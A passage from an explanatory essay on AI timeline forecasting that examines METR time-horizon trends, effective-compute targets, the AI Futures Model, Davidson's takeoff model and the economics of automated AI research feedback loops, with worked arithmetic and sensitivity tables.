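The slope also gives an estimate of software progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which takes about 14 times as much effective compute. If physical compute grew about fourfold, software must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. That is close to the 2024 figure from Ho and colleagues, though theirs excludes post-training. But the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. The method also gives an odd result for recent years, because METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 would imply that software has been improving about 130-fold a year. More likely, new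 training methods have changed how much the horizon grows with compute, in which case a slope from two older families doesn't describe the latest models.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. These imply that compute keeps growing at about its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Compared with the simple trend, their forecast moves a 50% time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033 and delays an 80% horizon of one month by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because less of the progress toward that horizon happens before the slowdown. If the slight bend in the data is real, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

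These delays already look too long, mainly because the starting point has moved. METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 16 hours. Reaching a month of work (about 167 hours) from there takes 3.4 doublings, or about two years even at the old seven-month pace. That puts the milestone in 2028, when the projected slowdown is only beginning. A slowdown after 2028 would therefore have little effect on this forecast, though it could greatly change a forecast for 2032 that needs many more doublings.

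The model also assumes that only chips limit research. Including human researchers in the model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including large numbers of AI researchers could change the result much more. The paper explicitly excludes a feedback loop in which AI labour keeps improving software without more chips, so its forecasts apply only until such a loop begins, if it ever does.

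### Where the target comes from

The second conversion needs a target, the effective compute at which AI can do a given job. Older forecasts based this target on biology. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. Its median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050. Tom Davidson's later model kept this kind of target but assumed that AI would speed up research before reaching it, and gave a date of 2040.

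According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating Davidson's model for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The Project takes this as a sign that the approach has done well. The update also shows how much a forecast date can move when the assumed growth rates change and the target stays the same.

The AI Futures Model, the group's replacement for the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, sets the target with METR's time horizons instead. Its milestone is the automated coder. In the model's precise definition, a company could remove all its human coders, run automated coders on 5% of its compute, and make progress as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI help. One of the developers described how the program calculates the date, in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of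 the announcement on a discussion forum:

1. The program simulates past and future progress as if only humans did the research. This gives an effective compute for each date, so METR's trend of horizon against date becomes a trend of horizon against effective compute.
2. It extends that trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. The effective compute at that point is the target.
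3. It draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve reaches 100% at the target, and an estimate of how much AI helps coders today fixes its slope.
4. It runs the simulation again with AI doing its share of the coding. Research speeds up, software improves faster, and effective compute reaches the target earlier than it would with humans alone.

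The model uses time horizon only to set the target. The developer wrote that the team wanted to set the target in other ways too, to make the result more robust, but ran out of time before the launch.

Lifland's version requires a horizon of about 125 years of human work. A reader called this "complete overkill" for the point at which coding stops being the bottleneck in research, and one of the authors agreed and had set a lower value. Another reader defended it as a rough allowance for the tacit knowledge that people pick up in a job. The *AI 2027* model had used only 10 years for Lifland's superhuman coder, even though that milestone has stricter speed and cost requirements.

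### When each doubling costs the same

The trend in step 2 can speed up or slow down. A parameter that METR calls the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how many orders of magnitude of effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes, relative to the previous doubling. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% fewer than the last. At 1, every doubling takes the same number, and above 1, each takes more. This is the old argument about superexponential growth, applied to compute instead of months, and the amounts needed for successive doublings again form a geometric series.

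The next table applies this to GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. It assumes that the first doubling of that horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute, a figure from Whitfill's paper, and that effective compute grows 12-fold every year. The arithmetic for the parameter is similar to the AI Futures Model's, but the table isn't that model's own calculation and leaves out any help from AI.

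| Each doubling takes | Extra effective compute for 3 years of work | Years | Extra effective compute for 125 years of work | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 10⁵·¹ | 5 | 10⁵·⁷ | 5 |
| 5% less | 10⁶·⁷ | 6 | 10⁸·³ | 8 |
| The same | 10⁹·¹ | 8 | 10¹²·⁷ | 12 |
| 5% more | 10¹²·⁷ | 12 | 10²⁰·⁵ | 19 |

Raising the parameter from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the target for 125 years of work by about 10 million, a far larger factor than any plausible error in counting chips.

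The full model's forecast is also very sensitive to this parameter. Kokotajlo reports that with his inputs, setting it to 1 moves the forecast date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. The developer, starting from the website's default settings, raised it only to 0.99 and got January 2040. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, says that the parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

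The results differ so much because the parameter's effect depends on the other inputs. If an automated coder needs a 125-year horizon, many more doublings remain, each requiring the full amount of compute, than if a horizon of a few years is enough. Forecasts that reach the 2030s are pushed later still, because the model assumes compute will grow more slowly then.

Kokotajlo found that a factor of 1 still gives 2030, only a year later than his main result, if the horizon doubles about every four months, as it seems to have done recently. He wasn't sure this was a fair test, because someone who rejects superexponential growth probably has a different idea of what a long horizon means and so should also choose a different threshold.

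In December 2025 he leaned towards thinking that the fast pace was temporary and came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had begun to spend much more compute on it in 2024, but once it took up most of their training compute they could no longer increase it so quickly, so the trend should fall back towards its long-run rate. METR's measurements for the first half of 2026 don't show this slowdown, though it could still come. In January METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at a little over five hours. At a seven-month doubling time, the best horizon would still have been below 10 hours in May, when METR listed 16 or more.

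### The authors' sensitivity analysis

The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis and gave the five most influential inputs the main sliders on the model's website. Kwa's notes on the analysis name three inputs to which the date of the automated coder is very sensitive:

- how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets
- how long a doubling takes at present
- how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

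The time from an automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Research taste is the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. The notes also list several inputs that could extend this period beyond six and a half years, starting with how far AI has to surpass the best human researcher before it matches top experts in every other field.

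The three inputs that matter most for the automated coder all belong to the second conversion. This is a problem for the model, because METR's data provide some evidence about the present doubling time but very little about the other two inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

Compute still affects the forecast, partly through the earlier steps. With median inputs, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the comparable *AI 2027* calculation. The authors attribute about one of those years to slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff, and about another to counting the compute that experiments need, which the old model ignored. They attribute two more to AI contributing less to research, and the last to new parameter estimates,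 mostly for the time horizon.

Changing one slider at a time can also give confusing results. A reader noticed that raising the difficulty factor from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened both the wait for an automated coder and the takeoff from there to superintelligence, which went from 2.7 years to more than four. This looked like a mistake because the time horizon is supposed to affect only the first stage. The developer then delayed the automated coder to about 2040 by using a slower present doubling time instead, and got the same takeoff of four years and two months. The difficulty factor seemed to lengthen takeoff mainly by postponing it to a period when compute grows more slowly.

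Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's date. Lifland's inputs give a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moves it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors he hasn't found yet and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't track separately. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085. Kokotajlo moves his median from 2029 to 2030.

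### Whether benchmark ability is useful ability

This arithmetic assumes that more effective compute brings the abilities that jobs require. The best-known statement of that view before *AI 2027* was "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another equally large increase in effective compute would produce something like an expert researcher by 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means giving models tools and better ways of working so they can use abilities they already have.

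In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) accepts that compute will grow but disputes how forecasts convert that compute into capability. The critique lists four leaps of faith: that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high-school student, that language models can reason, that training data will not run short, and that researchers will stop models from making things up.

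The first objection is that the strengths of people and models are too different to compare on one scale. The language models of 2024 could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but they also invented court cases and recommended glue for thickening pizza sauce. If they had matched high-school students, they would already have been doing many more of the jobs that high-school students do. Kannegieter thinks tools do not solve this, because a model with internet access still has to judge which information to trust.

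Some of the evidence is out of date. Kannegieter cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised text is of little help, as evidence that models could not reason. The best model had scored 43% by July 2024, while people averaged 84%. Two years later, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the test. The best model scored below 1% on the much harder third version when it came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that version under the organisation's standard conditions.

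Kannegieter had written that tests like ARC measure what matters for AGI. By that standard, the claim that language models can't reason no longer holds. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and a critic can fairly say that solving puzzles is not the same as doing a job. The stronger part of the critique did not depend on the 43% figure.

The objection about reliability is a good example because the forecasting models can quantify it. Kannegieter points out that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was 90% accurate, and that an AI researcher that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. Given that gap, Whitfill's slope implies that raising the success rate from 50% to 80% on tasks of the same length takes about 35 times as much effective compute. That would take about 17 months if effective compute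 grew 12-fold a year. METR's headline numbers don't directly measure performance at 99% reliability, which many jobs would need. On this view, unreliability delays useful AI, possibly by years, but doesn't prevent it. Kannegieter mostly agrees, and says that none of the four problems is inherently unsolvable.

The data objection applies to the first conversion as much as the second, since extra compute is less useful without good training data. Kannegieter cites a median estimate that high-quality public data could run out by 2028, and adds that much of what experts know has never been written down. Lifland adjusts for data, which suggests that he takes the problem seriously, but he expects it to lengthen timelines only "a bit".

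METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score, and AI systems do much worse on the less structured ones. A reader of the *AI Futures Model* asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do so with much less feedback, which is a very different ability.

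Kokotajlo has his own doubts about the measurements. As he understands it, the people who set the times for longer tasks were more skilled than those who set the times for shorter ones. METR's method of fitting the curve can also, strangely, give a model a shorter horizon when it gets better at some group of tasks. He guesses that neither problem matters much in practice.

The AI Futures Project handles the gap between tests and real work mainly by requiring a very long time horizon. Lifland's 125 years only makes sense as an allowance for everything METR's tasks leave out. This is better than ignoring the gap, but it answers the critics' main question with a guess. As with the older curve, a higher threshold delays the forecast only slightly if doublings get steadily easier. In the first row of the table above, raising the threshold from 3 years to 125 adds less than a year.

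### Measuring automation directly

Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much more coders get done with AI than without it, if someone had measured it well every six months. Kwa's model for METR takes a step in that direction. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and it doesn't use time horizons. Effective compute determines the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, through an S-shaped curve:

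f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steep the curve is. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so that factor is between about 4.5 and 67.

Getting from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the steep end of Kwa's range and about 240 million times as much at the shallow end. Kwa starts with software improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, getting from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 years at the steep end and 7.5 years at the shallow end.

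In the full model, where automation also speeds up research, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. The two inputs that matter most are the steepness of the curve and how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Kwa thinks both would have to be unfavourable to push the date beyond 2036, unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

Kwa's model does not use the time horizon, so it lacks the parameter that could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its date is still close to the AI Futures Project's. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model. He built it in about 15 hours and describes his parameter values as educated guesses. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone can test the model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

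The S-curve also assumes that more compute will make the last tasks achievable as predictably as the first ones, but Kannegieter argues that the remaining tasks may be different in kind. An early rise in f can't show which view is right.

Even today's value of f is hard to estimate. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, but code varies enormously in value. Around the end of 2025, Kwa noted that one researcher thought AI was writing over 70% of Anthropic's code in October, most of it low-value. Kwa also noted that AI can add work nobody would otherwise have done instead of replacing what people do. Kwa's own range for January 2026 was 25% to 50%. With a curve of middling steepness, the difference between 25% and 50% corresponds to about 23 times as much effective compute, or about 15 months of progress.

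## How automated research feeds back into progress

An AI that contributes to AI research helps produce a better AI, which then contributes more to the next round of research. If this feedback is strong, software improves faster and faster, and forecasts based on a steady growth rate give dates that are too late, but if it is weak, AI speeds up research only briefly. AI companies already use their own models to write code, so most people accept that some feedback exists but disagree about how strong it is.

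The usual name for the loop, "recursive self-improvement", has several meanings. Some people use it for any feedback, some only for feedback that makes progress accelerate, and some only for AI that builds its successor without human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether there will be a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes its own progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. AI companies keep adding both, so progress can accelerate even if the loop is weak.

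### A growth equation with two parameters

The economists start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. Whitfill's model of compute slowdowns has the same form, with experimental compute in place of labour.

The exponent λ determines how much progress increases when more researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. At λ = 0.6, progress is only 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size keeps software efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.6, that growth rate falls by about a third each time software efficiency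 doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient lets the company run twice as much AI labour. L then grows in step with A, which gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months.

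| β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years | accelerates |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | holds |
| 0.9 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 78 months | 30 years | fades |

In the first row, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before, so efficiency becomes infinite after 64 months. The time horizon on *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve also became infinite in a finite time. Some resource would run out before then. Cunningham and colleagues expect λ and β to change as research hits bottlenecks, so a loop can sustain itself for a while and then stop.

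Even a fading feedback loop speeds up progress a lot. A human team of fixed size, working without AI, would take about 590 years to complete the ten doublings in the last row.

Evidence from other industries, from farming to semiconductors, shows that steady progress takes ever more researchers, which means β is above zero. Studies of software suggest the same. Progress could still accelerate, because AI labour can grow along with the software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that such feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. But full automation doesn't guarantee an acceleration. In the last row of the table, AI does all the research and progress still slows down, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

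### AI 2027's speed-up formula

The original timelines model behind *AI 2027* had no β. The forecasters estimated how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress in early 2025 (m₀) and how much it would do so once there was a superhuman coder (m₁). The program filled in the values between them:

V = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

P is the total progress needed for a superhuman coder and p is the progress so far, both in months at the 2024 pace. Equal steps of progress therefore multiply V by equal factors. The program then averaged V with 1, because it assumed that AI would not change the growth of computing power:

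overall speed = (V + 1) / 2

Suppose m₀ is 1.1, m₁ is 5 and P is 40 months. The overall speed starts at 1.05 and ends at 3, and the 40 months of progress take about 25 months.

The formula also gives speeds for past dates, where p is negative. Using Jurkovic's central values, titotal found that it implies research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the reference speed, which would make progress in early 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. The mismatch is even larger for algorithms alone. Since the compute half of the average never changes, an overall speed of 0.6 means that algorithms were improving at only 0.2 times the reference speed.

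titotal worked out that to give a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the formula would need a speed-up of only about 1.17 at the superhuman coder, which is hardly any speed-up at all.

The forecast applied the formula only to the future, and a curve can fit the past badly and still be roughly right about the next few years. But the backcast exposed a fault that also affects the forecast. A value of V below 1 would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. One way to avoid this is to apply the geometric growth only to the part of V above 1, which in the example grows from 0.1 to 4. V then approaches 1 further back in time, as it should. In the forecast, this change lowers V at the halfway point from 2.3 to 1.6 and lengthens the wait for a superhuman coder from 25 months to 29.

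In December 2025, the AI Futures Project disclosed a bug in this formula. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the bug caused only about half of the overestimate in speed-ups before the superhuman coder. The rest came from a deliberate choice of method that turned out to be too optimistic.

### Scarce chips and harder ideas

The critic whom Lifland credited with inspiring his May 2025 revision objected more broadly that no shortage could slow progress in the model, not even a shortage of the chips that experiments run on. The model let AI multiply the pace of research 10 or 20 times without accounting for the computing power this would require, so effective compute could rise to implausible levels on fixed hardware.

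The same critic argued that the forecast counted evidence twice. It cited the recent faster growth in METR's time horizons as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but its model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the faster growth by itself. Lifland replied that the two effects were separate and that both belonged in a forecast. Both could be real, but one short stretch of data can't fully support each of them.

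In the original model, an AI that permanently doubled the pace of software research would also permanently double the growth rate of software, no matter how hard the remaining ideas became to find. Its developers said they had not noticed this assumption. Later versions accounted for chips and diminishing returns.

Kwa's simpler model for METR shows in one line how chips and people can both limit research:

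dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra chips help. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour at 50% automation, 10 times as much at 90% and 100 times as much at 99%. If α is 0.6, research runs about 1.5, 4 and 16 times as fast at those levels as with no automation.

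Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are also the hardest to forecast. At 100% automation the equation divides by zero, so it can't describe research done without people.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy had already modelled chips, software and investment as a single feedback loop. It defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take a training run of 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, and that 20% automation would take a ten-thousandth of that. He called this ratio of 10,000 the effective compute gap.

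In Davidson's model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, and people move to the remaining ones. Once AI has automated 6% of tasks, investors start spending far more. AI also does more of the research on chips and software, which speeds up the later part of the move from 20% to full automation. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20% of tasks by about 2036 and all of them by 2040.

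Growth has since been faster than he expected. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it crosses a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years without AI's help, about as long as his whole takeoff took with it.

Davidson encouraged one reviewer to publish a critique with five reasons to expect later dates: bad training data, AI's lack of common sense, slower economic growth, a heavier penalty for parallel research and a war over Taiwan. The reviewer accepted the feedback loop itself. On economic growth, the reviewer gave the example of a trader who earns a bank $150,000 a year and is paid $100,000. A program that earns $140,000 and draws no salary will replace the trader, although it does the job slightly worse. Automation can therefore spread without raising output as much as Davidson assumed. Davidson agreed that his growth assumptions were unrealistic, but thought the share of GDP invested in AI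 mattered more.

The dispute about parallel work had a clearer effect on the dates. Davidson had set λ at 0.7, so ten times as many researchers would make 5 times as much progress. The reviewer pointed out that a study of machine learning Davidson cited had put λ between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, ten times as many researchers make only 1.26 times as much progress. Lowering λ to 0.1 moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2045. When a reader made the same change with assumptions that gave earlier dates, the delay was only two or three years.

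Davidson replied that part of the measured penalty arises because salaries rise and the average quality of researchers falls when a field grows quickly, so money buys less research. Copies of an AI don't get worse as their number grows. He added that a heavy penalty could even make the final jump larger, because a company can run fewer copies of an AI at a higher speed.

In Dean's example, the same chips could run either 440,000 copies of an AI or 1,000 copies 30 times as fast. The smaller, faster group gets less than half as much research done if λ is 0.7, but about 16 times as much if λ is 0.1. Davidson's argument therefore works only if the penalty is heavy. It also treats research as pure thinking, but an experiment that needs a month on a cluster of chips still takes a month however fast the AI is.

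The program applied its penalty for parallel work to all research output. Another reader objected that the penalty shouldn't apply when AI automates half of each researcher's work, because the same people would then work twice as fast without adding any work in parallel.

A second reviewer read Davidson's code to find out why it gave a strange result. Making full automation 1,000 times harder, while leaving 20% automation as hard as before, brought investors' wake-up forward by about two and a half years. The program used the seventh root of the gap in compute between 20% and full automation to space every level of automation, including those below 20%. With a gap of 10,000 times, automating 5% of tasks takes about a 27th of the compute needed for 20%, and with a gap of 10 million times it takes about a 316th. Making the late tasks harder therefore made the early ones easier, so investment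 came sooner.

The reviewer rewrote the code so that the two ends of the scale were independent, then tested a scenario in which one clever trick takes AI from 20% automation to 100%. This brought full automation forward by 3.4 years in the rewritten program, compared with a little over a year in the original. Changing Davidson's sliders would not have revealed this difference, because the spacing between the two ends was built into the code.

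The same reviewer doubted one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. In the program, this follows from widening the gap while holding everything else fixed, but in reality, whatever widens the gap might also delay AGI. For example, if the harder tasks need data that nobody has collected, takeoff would be slow and investors might lose interest. Davidson helped improve this review before it was published, as Lifland did with titotal's review.

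### From automated coding to superintelligence

For the final steps to superintelligence, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI or extra computing power, then divides by how much AI speeds up research. It estimates that going from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human would take 19 years of human work, and going from there to superintelligence would take 95. The speed-ups at these three milestones are 25, 250 and 2,000 times. If the speed-up grows geometrically between milestones, the 19 years shrink to about three and a half months and the 95 years to about two months.

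The 95-year estimate has a range of 2.4 years to a million years. At the same speeds, the low end would take a day and a half and the high end nearly 1,700 years. Because the range is so wide, the two-month figure describes one possible takeoff and is weak evidence of which takeoff is likely.

In that model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. The authors derived the diminishing returns behind this figure from another guess, how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. In their December 2025 model, they focus instead on research taste, and estimate how fast it improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. This is better evidence, although research taste might improve at a different pace from those measures.

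With median inputs and only research taste improving, each doubling now takes 20% longer than the last, so the feedback loop weakens. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as they did in the *AI 2027* model. Progress is faster in the complete model, which also includes extra chips and better coding.

The model gives a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its timeline forecasts. He also questions its finding that a later start means a slower takeoff, since companies that automate research later will have more chips when they do.

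*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act, three years later than *AI 2027* did. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had expected even a superhuman AI researcher only in 2031, so the 2030 date still assumes a fast feedback loop or an early start.

The strength of the loop also matters for the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. If λ is smaller than β, a cap on chips slows software progress more and more. If λ is larger, automated research could accelerate on existing chips, so governments would have to restrict the research itself.

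### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether today's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and raises the research effort of the company that uses it by x. They estimate that software efficiency eventually rises by about the same proportion, because research inputs and efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. The index rises about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, so the next model gains about 6.5x points. The loop sustains itself if this gain exceeds the original one point, which requires x to be above about 15%.

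Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers almost no benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded increase of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's own estimates of their productivity, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs chips. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or roughly 2% to 4% per point. But those rates are averages over 16 points, and the recent rate could be higher. If productivity doubled over the last four points, the current rate would be 19% per point, enough for the loop to sustain itself.

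The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It relies on the 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples every year. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the observed figure. If it grows tenfold, a 2026 estimate that Cunningham's paper also lists, the threshold falls to 7%. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

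So the calculation shows only that the loop looks too weak with one reasonable set of inputs. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also suggests estimating x from spending. One extra point on the index is equivalent to running about 15% to 30% more copies of the AI, judging by older data on the trade-off between training a model and running it. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. Companies don't publish this share, but the economists think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

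Researchers' use of AI is growing quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the tools useful, but not how much sooner they finish their research.

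Other measurements have the same limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company whose staff wrote all their own code until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and now hand whole files to coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That increase could reflect more experiments or just longer programs. A comparison of research decisions is closer to measuring what the AI Futures Project means by taste. In that comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

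Research could also speed up in some areas and stall in others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them almost free, training becomes about twice as efficient, but then improvement stops until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect bursts of progress like this because AI is best at problems where a computer can check the answer. They think AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other jobs. In that case, *AI 2027* would be right about the speed of research inside OpenBrain but wrong about how soon it transforms the economy.

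Some algorithms may also work only at large scale. If so, an automated laboratory could discover better methods but lack the chips to use them, and its progress would again depend on the chip supply.

A company could measure x much more directly by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one and comparing how much they achieve. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart on the index, so the test would be whether teams with 4.8 got 15% more research done.

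## Changing the inputs of a whole model

Until a company runs that experiment, reviewers must use inputs that nobody knows well. They can test how much this uncertainty affects a forecast by changing one input at a time, changing several together, substituting another group's forecasts or rebuilding part of the model. The best examples come from two forecasts older than *AI 2027*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model and Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach.

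Changing one input at a time is the easiest test, and it shows which inputs need more research. But it can badly understate the combined effect of errors in two inputs. Suppose a milestone needs 12 more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, and physical compute and software each contribute half an order of magnitude a year. The milestone is then 12 years away.

| Physical compute, orders of magnitude a year | Software, orders of magnitude a year | Years to the milestone |
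|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 60 |

Slowing either input alone adds eight years, but slowing both adds 48, because neither can then make up for the other. A reviewer who had run only the two separate tests might expect a combined delay of 16 years.

A reviewer who changes both inputs together also has to estimate how likely the combination is. If each input has a 10% chance of being slow and the two are unrelated, the chance of a 60-year wait is 1%. If both would slow for the same reason, such as investors losing interest in AI, the chance is close to 10%.

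### Biological anchors and the hardware test

Cotra's model estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the model starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra then made six estimates of how many operations it would take to train such an AI. The lowest, 10²⁴, is roughly what a brain performs during childhood, and the highest, 10⁴¹, is what all animal brains have performed during evolution. Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to an estimate of about 10³³.

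Three further inputs determine when a company can pay for that much training: the price of computation, how much companies will spend, and how quickly better software reduces the computation needed. The result was a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded the track records of well-known futurists, argued that changing the price of computation made the model behave absurdly. His figures came from a critique by the blogger nostalgebraist, and he misread the first of them, as the table shows.

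| Total hardware improvement, as Luu first read it | Correct reading | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 144 times | none | 34% |
| 864 times | 864 times | 52% |
| 86,400 times | 86,400 times | 66% |
| 8.6 million times | 8.6 million times | 78% |

The model's probability rises almost in a straight line with each order of magnitude of hardware improvement. The 34% figure assumes that hardware never improves, so the first 18 percentage points come from an 864-fold improvement, or about 6 points per order of magnitude. The next two steps add 7 and 6 points per order of magnitude. Luu originally took 34% as the figure for a 144-fold improvement. On that reading, a sixfold improvement from 144 to 864 added 18 points, while a further 10,000-fold improvement added only 26, which would be very odd in a model that spreads its probability over many orders of magnitude. Luu corrected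 the article after a reader pointed out the mistake.

Luu also complained that the hardware forecast came from someone who was not a semiconductor expert. Cotra's husband, who had helped with the report, replied that physics sets an upper limit on the forecast and ordinary extrapolation sets a lower one. He added that an uncertainty of seven orders of magnitude is enormous but hardly affects the forecast for the next 10 or 20 years. That is a good defence of the model's short-term results, but the 78% for 2100 depends on the hardware forecast, and changing that forecast could lower it to 34%.

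### Several changes at once

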